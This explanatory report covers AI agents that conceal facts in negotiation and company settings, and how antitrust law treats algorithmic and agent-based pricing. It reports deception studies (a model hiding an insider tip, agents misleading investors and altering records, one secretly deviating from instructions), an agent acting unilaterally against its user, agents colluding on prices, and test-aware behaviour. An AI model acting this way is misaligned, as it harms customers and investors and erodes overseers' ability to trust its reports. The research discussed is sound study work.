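When both sides use agents, the person harmed by concealment may never see the conversation. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what to sell, what to buy and at what price. The agents then negotiated in a workplace chat program, and no person could step in. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

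People whose agent ran on Haiku, the smaller model, got worse deals. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price in the market was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change prices, so the employees could not have made up for a weaker model that way.

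The employees did not notice the disadvantage either. They rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 employees who were represented by each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

This doesn't prove that the Opus agents concealed anything, and they may simply have bargained better. But the ratings suggest that customer satisfaction would be a poor way to detect concealment between agents. If people can't tell that they sold a bike for $27 less than they could have, they are unlikely to notice that the other agent withheld a fact. However, the employees were volunteers trading cheap items with colleagues, and a company buying a year's supply of steel would probably check its agent's deals more carefully.

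One agent in the same market was arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog. It explained a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model was playing a person online. The statement was false, but nobody's decision depended on it. A test that counted every false sentence would score it the same as a lie about a drill's battery, so the test should count only false statements about material facts.

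A buyer's agent can sometimes catch a lie on its own. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had an agent choose between options such as travel routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so the liar eventually contradicted an honest scout. As the rate of lying increased, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. This protection depends on having several sources to compare, so it doesn't help a buyer's agent that learns about a printer only from the seller's agent.

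### The agent's own firm

In an early experiment on misreporting to an employer, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023, *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*) made GPT-4 a trader at a simulated investment firm. The agent received an inside tip and traded on it, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It then consistently left out the tip when it explained the trade to its manager.

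GPT-4 is several generations old, but newer models also leave out material facts. Lynch and colleagues put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his startup. The files showed a $35,000 transfer to the founder's own account. They also included a note in which the company's lawyer told him not to announce a payout to investors until she had approved the figure. When the founder asked, the agent announced the payout without her approval. An investor wrote that the total looked low, and the founder asked for a short, friendly reply. The agent attributed the low total to ordinary closing costs and did not mention the transfer.

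The researchers then counted how often each model went further and altered the company's records. Over 20 runs each, DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

The founder knew about the transfer, so the agent hid nothing from the person giving it instructions. The lawyer and the investors did not know. A test of an agent inside a company therefore has to specify who should have learned the fact, because an agent can tell a dishonest manager everything and still leave the firm uninformed.

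An agent can also disclose too much. In another run of the same scenario, after the founder told it to stop, GPT-5.5 sent facts from his files to the lawyer and warned the investors not to rely on the notice. This run would get full marks on a test that rewarded only disclosure, but Lynch and colleagues also count it as a failure, because the agent might have been wrong about the fraud and could not take the messages back. They would have preferred it to refuse to help.

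In a different scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly departed from its instructions in 11 of 20 runs and, in at least one of them, admitted it only when asked directly. Several other models also changed work they objected to, but told the team. Asking directly takes little effort, and a firm could require its managers to ask an agent whether it left anything out of a report before anyone acts on the report.

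### Failing to share without hiding

Agents also leave out decisive facts when they have no reason to hide them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the worse option. Each agent also had private facts, which together showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model.

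Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of every other model. Guessing would have given 50%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could weigh the evidence. Anthropic compares the result to research on groups of people, who talk mostly about what everyone already knows. Some never volunteer the facts that only they have, and others don't press them once the group seems to agree.

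These agents all had the same goal. If agents with nothing to gain from concealment leave out decisive facts this often, an omission by a sales agent is weak evidence that it was protecting the sale. The researcher needs a comparison, which she can get by repeating the 200 conversations about the drill with an agent that has no sales target and is instructed only to advise. If that agent fails to volunteer the defect in 35% of conversations, against 40% for the sales agent, the sales target accounts for at most a small part of the sales agent's omissions. If the adviser's figure is 5%, the target probably accounts for most of them.

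A simple procedure can help when an agent is careless. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent in a real shop, run with Andon Labs, that used to promise customers over-optimistic delivery times. When new instructions made it look up prices and delivery times before answering, it quoted longer, more realistic times. A checklist of known defects might similarly help an agent that forgets to mention the battery, but it would help less with one that has read the entry and denies it.

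### How far to trust the results

Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would make models misbehave, and they adjusted the details to particular models. Their rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would mislead an investor. They also warn against ranking models by these rates, because a low score may only mean that the search missed a version that would have made that model misbehave. The scenarios still show that a model on the market can mislead an investor when given certain files and a certain request, and it is not unusual for a founder to want a payment kept quiet. To estimate how often this happens, a firm would have to test with its own products and ordinary customers.

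The instructions in Vending-Bench raise a similar doubt. They tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, which a model might reasonably read as permission to bluff in a game. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, since Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8 in the same benchmark. Fable 5 did not seem to think it had permission either, since Andon Labs reports that it described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before proposing it later in the same run. A firm can test how much its own prompt matters by running the drill test with its normal instructions, then without the sales target, and then with an explicit order to disclose known defects.

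The small number of runs is a more serious weakness. The September results rest on six solo runs per model and four Arena games. In other simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The many messages within a run are not independent, because an agent that writes itself a policy in January may follow it until December. Short conversations with a planted fact avoid this problem because each one starts afresh, and 200 of them cost little to run, although finding no concealment in them would not prove that the agent never conceals.

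Agents may also recognise a test, which could bias the results in either direction. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation, so it might treat real customers better. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because it was "probably against the rules", so it might behave worse where it expected no penalty. In the scenario where Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly departed from its instructions, it did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote that it might be in a test and in 4 of the other 8. These rates are similar (58% and 50%), but the sample is very small, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

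Evidence from real businesses would be better than evidence from simulations. In Anthropic's shop, the agents' main fault was eagerness to please. Even a second agent, installed as a manager to enforce discipline, tripled the number of refunds. In the simulation, by contrast, refunds went unpaid. This difference may come from the models rather than the setting, because the shop ran on older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Andon Labs also quotes Sonnet 4.5 choosing honesty over collusion in its simulated business.

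A deployer can get closer to an answer from its own records. If a shop added a drill's battery defect to its product data in March, it can sort every later conversation about that drill into the same three groups. These conversations were with real customers, so the agent could not have recognised them as a test. Few of the customers will have asked about the battery, so the records will give a good estimate of how often the agent stays silent about the defect, but a poor estimate of how often it falsely denies it.

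## Deciding whether there is an unlawful agreement

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, a firm that doesn't dominate its market may generally charge whatever customers will pay, as long as it sets its prices alone. A high collusion index therefore doesn't make a price unlawful, and an authority still has to show that two or more firms coordinated their prices.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination . . ., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel pricing software, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit read these words as requiring some form of agreement and covering only unreasonable restraints. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their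 associations and concerted practices if their object or effect is to restrict competition. A concerted practice is knowing coordination that falls short of an agreement. The UK's Chapter I prohibition, in the Competition Act 1998, has almost the same wording as Article 101.

An enforcer or court usually works through five questions:

1. Are there at least two independent firms?
2. Did they agree or, in the EU and UK, at least knowingly coordinate?
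3. Did non-public data from rivals pass through a common tool?
4. Is there a rim, that is, an agreement among the rivals themselves and not just separate contracts with a vendor?
5. Is the agreement illegal in itself, or must someone prove its effect on the market?

Rivals can make an unlawful agreement without pooling their data. The poster sellers Trod and GB eye agreed by email to fix prices, and each used its own software. But where rivals have never contacted one another, the data they all feed into one tool may be the best evidence that they agreed.

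Whether market effects must be proved largely determines how hard the case is to win. Under the US per se rule, courts condemn price fixing among competitors without examining its market effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires defining the market and weighing harm against benefits. EU and UK law similarly separate restrictions "by object" from those "by effect", although a firm may try to justify either kind by showing benefits that consumers share.

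### One firm or several

A firm cannot conspire with itself. The US Supreme Court held in *Copperweld* (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one firm under Section 1, because they have the same interests. European law reaches the same result by treating companies under common control as one undertaking, its term for a firm.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025) lists eight hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that Caesars Entertainment operated, including Caesars Palace and the Flamingo. If the pricing agents of those two hotels messaged each other and settled on $300 a night, guests might pay more, but Section 1 would not apply, because Caesars was always free to choose both rates. Laws on monopolies and mergers may still limit what such a company does.

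So the number of separate firms matters, not the number of agents. Eight agents working for Caesars all act for one firm. If one vendor's agent sets rates for six rival hotels, six firms are involved. Businesses that share a brand can also count as separate. In *American Needle* (2010), the Supreme Court treated the teams of the National Football League as separate decision-makers when they licensed their logos together. Many hotels under one brand have different owners, and an agent that the brand supplies to all of them could be the hub of a conspiracy.

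### Inferring an agreement

Plaintiffs seldom have emails like GB eye's, so US courts accept circumstantial evidence of an agreement. Parallel prices alone are not enough, because each firm may have reacted to the same costs or followed the others. A plaintiff also needs "plus factors", facts that point to an agreement. The Third Circuit looks for a motive to conspire, acts against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanges of assurances or confidential data.

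Evidence of motive or of acting against self-interest does little to prove an agreement when there are only a few sellers. If the rival's software would match any price cut, the phone-charger shop's most profitable choice is to hold its price, even though declining to undercut the rival seems to go against its own interest. Cases about pricing software therefore tend to depend on confidential data.

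What plaintiffs must show depends on the stage of the case. When a defendant asks a US court to dismiss a claim, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether they make an agreement plausible. On a later motion for summary judgment, the plaintiffs need evidence. Both appeals rulings on pricing algorithms concern dismissal, so they are a guide to what plaintiffs must allege but do not establish what any software did.

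### Concerted practices in Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has long held that each firm must decide its own conduct on the market. A firm may adapt to what its rivals do, but may not have direct or indirect contact with them that reveals or influences anyone's plans. A single contact can be enough to break this rule. If a firm learns a rival's intentions and stays in the market, the court presumes that it used what it learned.

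*Eturas* (2016) applied this to a shared computer system. Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through a booking system run by a company called Eturas. In 2009 the system's administrator messaged the agencies through it to announce a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software to enforce the cap. An agency that used to take 5% off a €1,000 holiday now sold it for €970 instead of €950 unless it took extra technical steps. The agencies had not spoken to one another, and some said they had never read the message.

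The court held that a national court may presume an agency took part if the agency knew of the message and did nothing. The agency could rebut this presumption by objecting to the administrator, reporting the matter to the authorities or showing that it kept giving larger discounts. Sending the message did not by itself prove that anyone had read it, but the authority could rely on other consistent indications that the agency knew of it, as long as the agency had a fair chance to answer them.

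In *VM Remonts*, from the same year, a Latvian town invited bids to supply food to its schools. A subcontractor prepared one company's bid and used it as a reference to prepare the bids of two competitors. The court held that a firm is liable for what an independent service provider does if the firm directed or controlled the provider, if it knew of the anticompetitive aims and meant to contribute to them, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk.

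American law sometimes comes close to *Eturas*. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them and demanded minimum ticket prices. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement because the distributors knew what the chain wanted from all of them and went along with it. But an American plaintiff must prove that the firms went along with the plan, whereas in Europe a firm that knew of the plan must show that it did not. In the EU, telling a rival about future prices can also be an infringement by object, while US courts treat an exchange of information as a reason to suspect price fixing, or judge it by its effects.

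The European Commission's 2023 *Horizontal Guidelines*, which set out how it applies Article 101 to dealings between competitors, extend these principles to algorithms. The Commission treats a shared algorithm that makes decisions using several competitors' sensitive data as an indirect exchange of information. UK authorities must normally decide cases consistently with *Eturas* and *VM Remonts*, because both judgments came before the UK left the EU.

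The judgments fit AI agents fairly well. Suppose a booking platform sends hotels a message that weekend discounts will end, and at one hotel only the pricing agent reads it. The Commission and the CMA treat an agent much like an employee, and in EU law a firm is liable for what its employees do even if its managers don't know about it. On that view, the hotel has received the message and must object or keep discounting. The hotel would reply that *Eturas* requires a person to be aware of the message, and neither judgment settles that point. If a vendor ran the agent, *VM Remonts* would probably apply instead, and much would depend on what the hotel could have foreseen.

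### The same software in Las Vegas and Atlantic City

Two groups of hotel guests in the United States sued over GuestRev, a Cendyn product that takes in a hotel's rates and bookings and recommends a price for each room at least daily. A hotel can put it on autopilot, so that the prices go straight into its booking system, and staff need special permission to override them. Both groups alleged that hotels accept 90% of its recommendations.

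| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement at issue on appeal | Each hotel's licence with Cendyn | An agreement among the hotels |
| Rivals' confidential data | Guests did not allege pooling | Guests alleged pooling |
| When the hotels adopted the software | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Ruling | Dismissal upheld, August 2025 | Claim reinstated, July 2026 |

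The Las Vegas guests gave up their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another and argued only that the licences, taken together, raised prices. Judge Bea, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a licence obliges the hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply software, but does not limit how anyone prices a room. He compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels may all start charging for late check-out, but each still wants to win guests from the others.

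In footnotes, Bea left open whether the result would have changed if Cendyn had passed confidential data between the hotels, and whether a firm restrains trade when it gives a third party binding control over its prices. The question of control may well come up again with AI agents, because a hotel that lets a vendor's agent post rates without approval gives up more control than a hotel whose staff can still reject them. The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the ruling stood. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2026.

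A district judge dismissed the Atlantic City claim in 2024, but the Third Circuit reversed. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the reversal as the first time a federal appeals court let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. The district judge had noted that the hotels adopted the software over fourteen years and kept the final say on prices. The Third Circuit focused instead on the fact that all of them were using it by mid-2018 and that rates then rose together while occupancy fell. The guests alleged that each hotel knew its recommendations drew on the others' live data, that Cendyn, the software vendor, scored hotels on how often they overrode its recommendations, and that a Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The judges held that these allegations together made it plausible that the hotels had agreed with one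 another, forming the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

The price data is weaker evidence of collusion than the judges suggested. According to the guests, the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them, but US inflation over those years was about 14%. Hard Rock, one of the defendants, showed no clear price trend and mostly filled more of its rooms. Because overnight guests also gamble, the judges could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for casino hotels keeping rates high while rooms stood empty. But a hotel that switched from trying to fill its rooms to maximising its profit on them would also raise rates and lose some guests, and Bea considered such a change lawful.

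The alleged pooling is harder to explain innocently, because a hotel has little reason to let rivals benefit from its live bookings unless it also benefits from theirs.

*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that the Supreme Court will have to resolve a conflict between the two rulings. The rulings are compatible on pooled data, though, because Bea wrote that an allegation of pooled data might have changed his analysis. Neither court has determined what GuestRev does with the data, and the Atlantic City guests now have to prove what they alleged.

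### What Yardi's software does with the data

In *Duffy v. Yardi*, renters in Washington State accuse landlords of fixing rents through Yardi's software, which recommends rents. *Yardi Systems Loses Bid to Toss Algorithm Price-Fixing Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that the judge found in December 2024 that the renters had plausibly alleged a per se violation. The judge let the case proceed even though the landlords had never met as a group.

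In *Mach v. Yardi*, a similar case under California law, Yardi produced early evidence of how its software works, and the court gave judgment for the defendants in October 2025. Inside Class Actions calls it the first case to test such a theory at summary judgment. Yardi (2025) maintains that the software "by design cannot" use a client's confidential prices to recommend rents.

Yardi also handed over its source code in Washington, but with less success so far. On 13 October 2026 the judge largely denied its request for summary judgment and let the renters seek evidence from landlords (Riley, 2026, *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*). By 1 December the renters had added more landlords to the case (Beck, 2026, *Renters Add More Landlords To Yardi Price-Fixing Suit*). The judge has not ruled that the software pools data.

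Source code will probably be less useful as evidence in a case about an AI agent, because a language model's code doesn't show what the model learned from its training data or what someone put in its prompt. An investigator would need the training records, the prompts and a list of the documents the agent could search.

### RealPage and its consent terms

In August 2024, the US Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage, the largest vendor in the rent cases to face the government. They added several large landlords as defendants in January 2025, and the department settled with RealPage that November. *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech Daniel Glad gave on 14 May 2026 as head of the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, summarises the main terms. RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old and may not report rents for any area smaller than a state. It must also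 accept a court-appointed monitor and follow a written antitrust compliance policy that the department has approved.

Other accounts describe the settlement as stricter. According to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), RealPage may not use competitors' non-public data at all when its software calculates a rent, and may not train its models on active leases. If so, the twelve-month limit would matter mainly for training. The Justice Department's *Final Judgment* defines an active lease as one in effect for a unit on a given date.

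Accounts of the state-level limit also differ. Glad describes it as a limit on reporting, whereas National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* says it bars the models from estimating geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. A reporting limit stops a landlord in Nashville from seeing what its neighbours charge, while a limit on the models stops the software from using confidential leases to estimate that one district of Nashville can bear a higher rent. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that restricted price cuts.

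Under these terms, a landlord can still get a recommendation based on its own vacancies and the rents other landlords advertise, but not one based on the discount the building across the street gave a tenant last week.

The settlement does not decide whether RealPage broke the law. Nine states, including California and Oregon, are still suing the company, and a judge refused in October 2026 to throw out their case (Oregon Business Report, *Rent-pricing case moves forward*, 2026). New Jersey's separate case is also going ahead, because the state alleges that all but one of the landlords largely gave up their own pricing decisions (Koenig, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*, 2026). Renters' private class action ended in court-approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026).

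In July 2026 the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement of its claim against the landlord Willow Bridge. The department alleged that Willow Bridge and competing landlords agreed with RealPage to align their pricing when they licensed its products and shared data, understanding the likely effect. On this theory the agreement is between each landlord and RealPage, so there is no need to prove a "rim", meaning an agreement among the landlords themselves. Without a rim, however, the department would normally have to prove harm to competition.

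### The Justice Department's three questions

Glad also asked what happens when the hub is a large language model. He said he was not "previewing a charging theory", so his speech is a guide to what prosecutors will investigate, not a statement of the law. He mentioned no criminal case over a pricing tool that rivals shared, but prosecutors had charged people who used software to run an ordinary cartel. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's US marketplace, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers and using pricing algorithms to carry out the agreement.

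Glad first asked what the agreement is. In his example, two competitors feed non-public data into the same model and follow its recommendations, and the analysis starts with whether each understood that its data would shape the other's recommendations. He added that, by default, most AI providers train on what users type, so a model could become the hub of an agreement if competing users know this. That default is common for consumer accounts, but business contracts often exclude this training. A firm whose staff paste next month's prices into a free chatbot is therefore at greater risk than one with a contract that keeps its data separate.

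Glad next asks where intent lies when a model, and not a manager, designs the pricing rule. He looks for it in the people who decide to feed data into the system and follow its recommendations. A manager who sends an agent to coordinate with rivals is in the same position as one who sends a colleague. This answer is less useful when the manager asked only for higher profits and the agent contacted a rival without being told to. Glad cites Asil and Wollmann (2023), who think criminal liability is probable if an AI tool communicates with a competitor's pricing manager. In that situation, at least one person knows about the contact. When two agents communicate without anyone knowing, it is hard to find the human decision that Glad's answer depends on.

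Finally, Glad thinks the per se rule applies if competitors have agreed to stop competing, including through an understanding that they will all follow the algorithm. Without such an agreement, or rim, he treats the arrangement as a vertical one between a supplier and its customers, subject to the rule of reason. Bea went further in *Gibson*, holding that the licences did not restrain trade in hotel rooms at all, so there was nothing to weigh under that rule. Glad used both hotel cases as examples of claims that failed for lack of a rim. About eleven weeks later the Third Circuit reinstated one of them, which makes his account of the law somewhat too favourable to vendors.

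### Three examples

Suppose four separately owned hotels compete in a town, and each uses an AI agent to set its rates. Rates rise from £100 to £120 although costs have not changed. Whether the hotels have broken the law depends on how their agents arrived at the higher rates.

| | One vendor's tool with pooled data | Same general model, separate data | Separate agents, public listing |
|---|---|---|---|
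| Independent firms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-public rival data in a common tool | Yes | No | No |
| Rim | Plausible if each hotel knows about the pooling | Needs other evidence | None |
| Section 1 | Probably survives dismissal; per se if the rim is proved | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| Article 101 and Chapter I | Probably a concerted practice | Probably lawful | Normally lawful |

With pooled data, the vendor's agent uses every hotel's bookings to work out prices. When all four hotels are nearly full on a Saturday in August, it tells each of them to charge £120. The managers need not have met. If the vendor's brochure explains that the rates reflect "live data from hotels near you" and the managers sign up, each knows that their hotel is sharing its data in return for rates based on the others' data. In the United States, this resembles what the Atlantic City guests alleged. In the EU or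 the UK, a hotel that read the brochure and kept using the tool would struggle to claim that it had acted alone. A manager who had no way of knowing about the pooling has a better defence in all three jurisdictions.

In the next example, each of four hotels writes its own instructions for the same commercial language model and gives it only its own records and public rates. Anthropic's experiments suggest that copies of a model tend to make similar choices, so the four agents may still reach similar prices. But the law allows competitors to use the same supplier. Bea pointed out that forbidding this would force a hotel to choose a possibly inferior service because its rivals had already hired the better one. There could be an unlawful agreement if the hotels agreed to adopt the model together, if they knew the developer had trained it on their confidential prices, or if a vendor sold it to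 all four as a way to avoid price wars.

It is usually lawful for agents to match publicly listed prices, even if they behave exactly like a cartel. For example, one hotel's agent might post £120 on a booking site, other hotels' agents match it, and each learns that if it cuts its rate, the others will too. US courts hold that such conscious parallelism does not violate Section 1, and EU and UK law let firms adapt to what their rivals do. The reason is partly practical. The American lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could not sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices when setting its own.

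The listing must actually be public. In a later judgment in the RealPage litigation, the Justice Department counts as public the asking price that a landlord would give anyone who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter. Information can still be public if a third party charges a subscription for it. Competitors can also negotiate through published prices. In the early 1990s the Justice Department sued US airlines that had used a shared fare database to announce future fares, watch the response and revise them before selling many tickets, and the airlines settled. If a hotel's agent kept posting rates for dates on which it had no rooms to sell, and rivals' agents did the same in response, an authority could argue that the posts were messages to competitors rather than offers to guests.

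Private messages between the agents would change the result more clearly. If the agents of two seaside hotels used them to agree on minimum prices, as agents did in Anthropic's pricing game, a European authority could attribute the messages to the hotels and treat them as an agreement. An American court would have messages worded as an agreement, but would still have to decide whether two firms can have a meeting of minds when nobody at either firm knew about it. That question did not arise in the hotel or rent cases, because in all of them people chose a vendor and signed a contract.

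### Whether existing law is enough

Glad thinks that existing law can deal with software, because people choose the tool, decide what data goes into it and rely on its output. The Third Circuit quotes a well-known version of this argument by Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission. She argued that if it isn't acceptable for "a guy named Bob" to collect every firm's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, it probably isn't acceptable for an algorithm either.

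A broader rule could also catch firms that are competing. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that use the same pricing formula in a spreadsheet would be breaking the law. The judges accepted the warning but treated the spreadsheet example as different, because a spreadsheet doesn't collect one station's confidential data and use it to advise another.

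Others think the law misses coordination by machines. Two groups that supported the guests, the Open Markets Institute and the American Antitrust Institute, warned the Third Circuit that AI would let cartels fix prices without interacting. According to Mealey's *Hotel Pricing Amici Warn Antitrust Law Must Keep Up With AI* (2025), they wanted courts to focus more on the conduct's effect on prices and less on human action. The court did not adopt that test, and the guests won by alleging pooled data and knowing reliance on it. But the court did not dispute that antitrust law may be poorly equipped for future technology.

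The Bob comparison works well for a vendor that pools data, but it does not cover Fish's GPT-4 agents, which charged high prices with no vendor between them, no shared data and no instruction to cooperate. The fact that people chose the agents does not establish an agreement either. If four hotel managers separately install an agent that each expects to follow its rivals, they act intentionally but have not agreed, because none of them has made a promise to the others or relied on one from them.

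How much this gap matters depends on how often agents coordinate in real markets without pooling data or exchanging messages, and there is little evidence on this. Authorities can concentrate on vendors and data if such coordination is rare, but they will need a rule that does not depend on an agreement if it becomes common. Some US states have begun to create such rules by legislating on pricing algorithms.

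## Choosing a rule for high prices without an agreement

Legislators who want to act against high prices that agents reach on their own must decide what to forbid. A ban on high prices would turn competition authorities into price regulators. If the law instead forbade firms to react to one another, it would face Donald Turner's old objection that a court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices. MLex (2026) reported that Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, raised the same problem about AI at a conference in March 2026.

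Most proposals avoid this problem by regulating something easier to define, such as the data that rivals share or how a program responds to a price cut. The two-firm market that researchers use to test agents is convenient for comparing these proposals. Each firm's cost is 1 and the competitive price is 1.47. Suppose both agents charge 1.70 after watching each other's public prices, without sharing a vendor or exchanging messages.

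### Restricting shared tools and data

The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025) amended the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust statute, effective 1 January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology, including software, that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or a commercial term such as output. A firm may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also may not use or distribute one and coerce someone else into adopting the price the algorithm recommends, and a plaintiff can prove coercion without proving an agreement.

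The act does not define coercion. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, infers from legislative materials that the word covers penalising firms that decline a recommended price. A vendor that charged hotels an extra fee each time they overrode its rates would probably be coercing them. It is less clear whether repeated phone calls from a sales representative urging hotels to accept the rates would count as coercion.

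The definition of a common pricing algorithm covers public as well as private data, according to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the final bill, but it leaves out tools that a firm builds and uses alone. Two shops that give the same commercial language model each other's advertised prices may be using a common pricing algorithm. They still break no law, because they have neither agreed nor coerced anyone. The lack of an agreement is also a better reason why the act would not apply to Yardi's rent software than the one in SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market*. That article puts the software outside the definition because a court found no sharing of clients' data, but the definition does not require sharing.

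So AB 325 does nothing about the price of 1.70 in the example. Bill digests in CalMatters' *AB 325* (2025) show that early versions would have banned any pricing algorithm that used rivals' non-public data or had been trained on it, and would have restricted algorithms that several firms in a market used, whatever data they used. A later draft applied to a firm that knew or should have known that others were using the same tool. The legislature dropped all of these provisions. In SCOCAblog's view, it did so because the risk of deterring useful software was too high.

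A rule about what firms should have known could also lead them to avoid finding out. SCOCAblog raises this objection to a broader proposal that would let firms use any algorithm but hold them liable for conduct they knew or should have known would facilitate collusion. Adam Cella, a lawyer for a US House antitrust subcommittee, instead expects companies to make sure they know when their tools are colluding, because it is in their interest. That seems doubtful for a firm whose margins are rising, since it gains nothing from looking into the cause.

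AB 325's new pleading standard may matter more in practice than its rules on algorithms. It applies to every complaint under the Cartwright Act, including those about cartels that use no algorithm. Plaintiffs need only allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not facts that tend to exclude independent action. Hotel guests suing in a California court should therefore find it easier to reach discovery, when they can demand a vendor's records, though federal judges will probably keep applying federal pleading rules. Because a defendant that loses may owe three times the damages, some firms are likely to settle weak claims.

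New York's law goes further but applies only to housing. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) covers software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two separate owners or managers, analysing them and recommending rents or other terms. The act bars anyone from knowingly or recklessly facilitating an agreement among landlords not to compete, for example by licensing the software. It also treats a landlord that knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the software's recommendation as a party to an unlawful agreement, without requiring proof that the landlord agreed to anything.

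The law took effect on 15 December 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025). On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the landlord rule. RealPage had argued that the rule violates the constitutional protection of free speech. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that the judge treated a price recommendation as commercial speech even when software generates it. A state may restrict commercial speech only if the restriction reasonably fits its aim. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) reports that the judge read the rule as forbidding a landlord to follow the advice of a consultant who had merely used software to analyse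 public rents.

The judge called the decision a "close call", and the attorney general has asked her to reconsider. RealPage opposed the request in late October (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). The rule against facilitators still applies, and the order does not stop private plaintiffs from suing landlords.

New Jersey's FAIR Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, may be harder to challenge because it targets rivals' non-public information and parallel pricing. Lowenstein Sandler notes that information counts as non-public in New Jersey unless it is available for free, whereas under the federal RealPage judgment, subscription data can count as public. A vendor using a paid database could therefore comply with the federal judgment but break New Jersey law.

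Congress has passed no comparable law. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar reintroduced in January 2025, would apply to every industry. It would ban pricing algorithms that use rivals' non-public data, and would presume an agreement in some cases where rivals use the same tool. A narrower bill, the End Rent Fixing Act, covers rental housing. Elizabeth Odette, who chairs the antitrust task force of the state attorneys general, said at the March conference that laws for one industry are more likely to succeed, and that some of the general drafts she had seen did not define AI or algorithmic pricing properly.

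The New York ruling makes it difficult for American legislators to choose which data to restrict. If they restrict only non-public data, agents can keep monitoring public prices. Restricting public data as well would invite a constitutional challenge and may stop a shopkeeper from using software to check a competitor's website. Legislators might have more success with rules for agents that set prices themselves, because such agents don't recommend anything to anyone, but the New York court did not decide that question.

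### Prohibiting certain pricing programs

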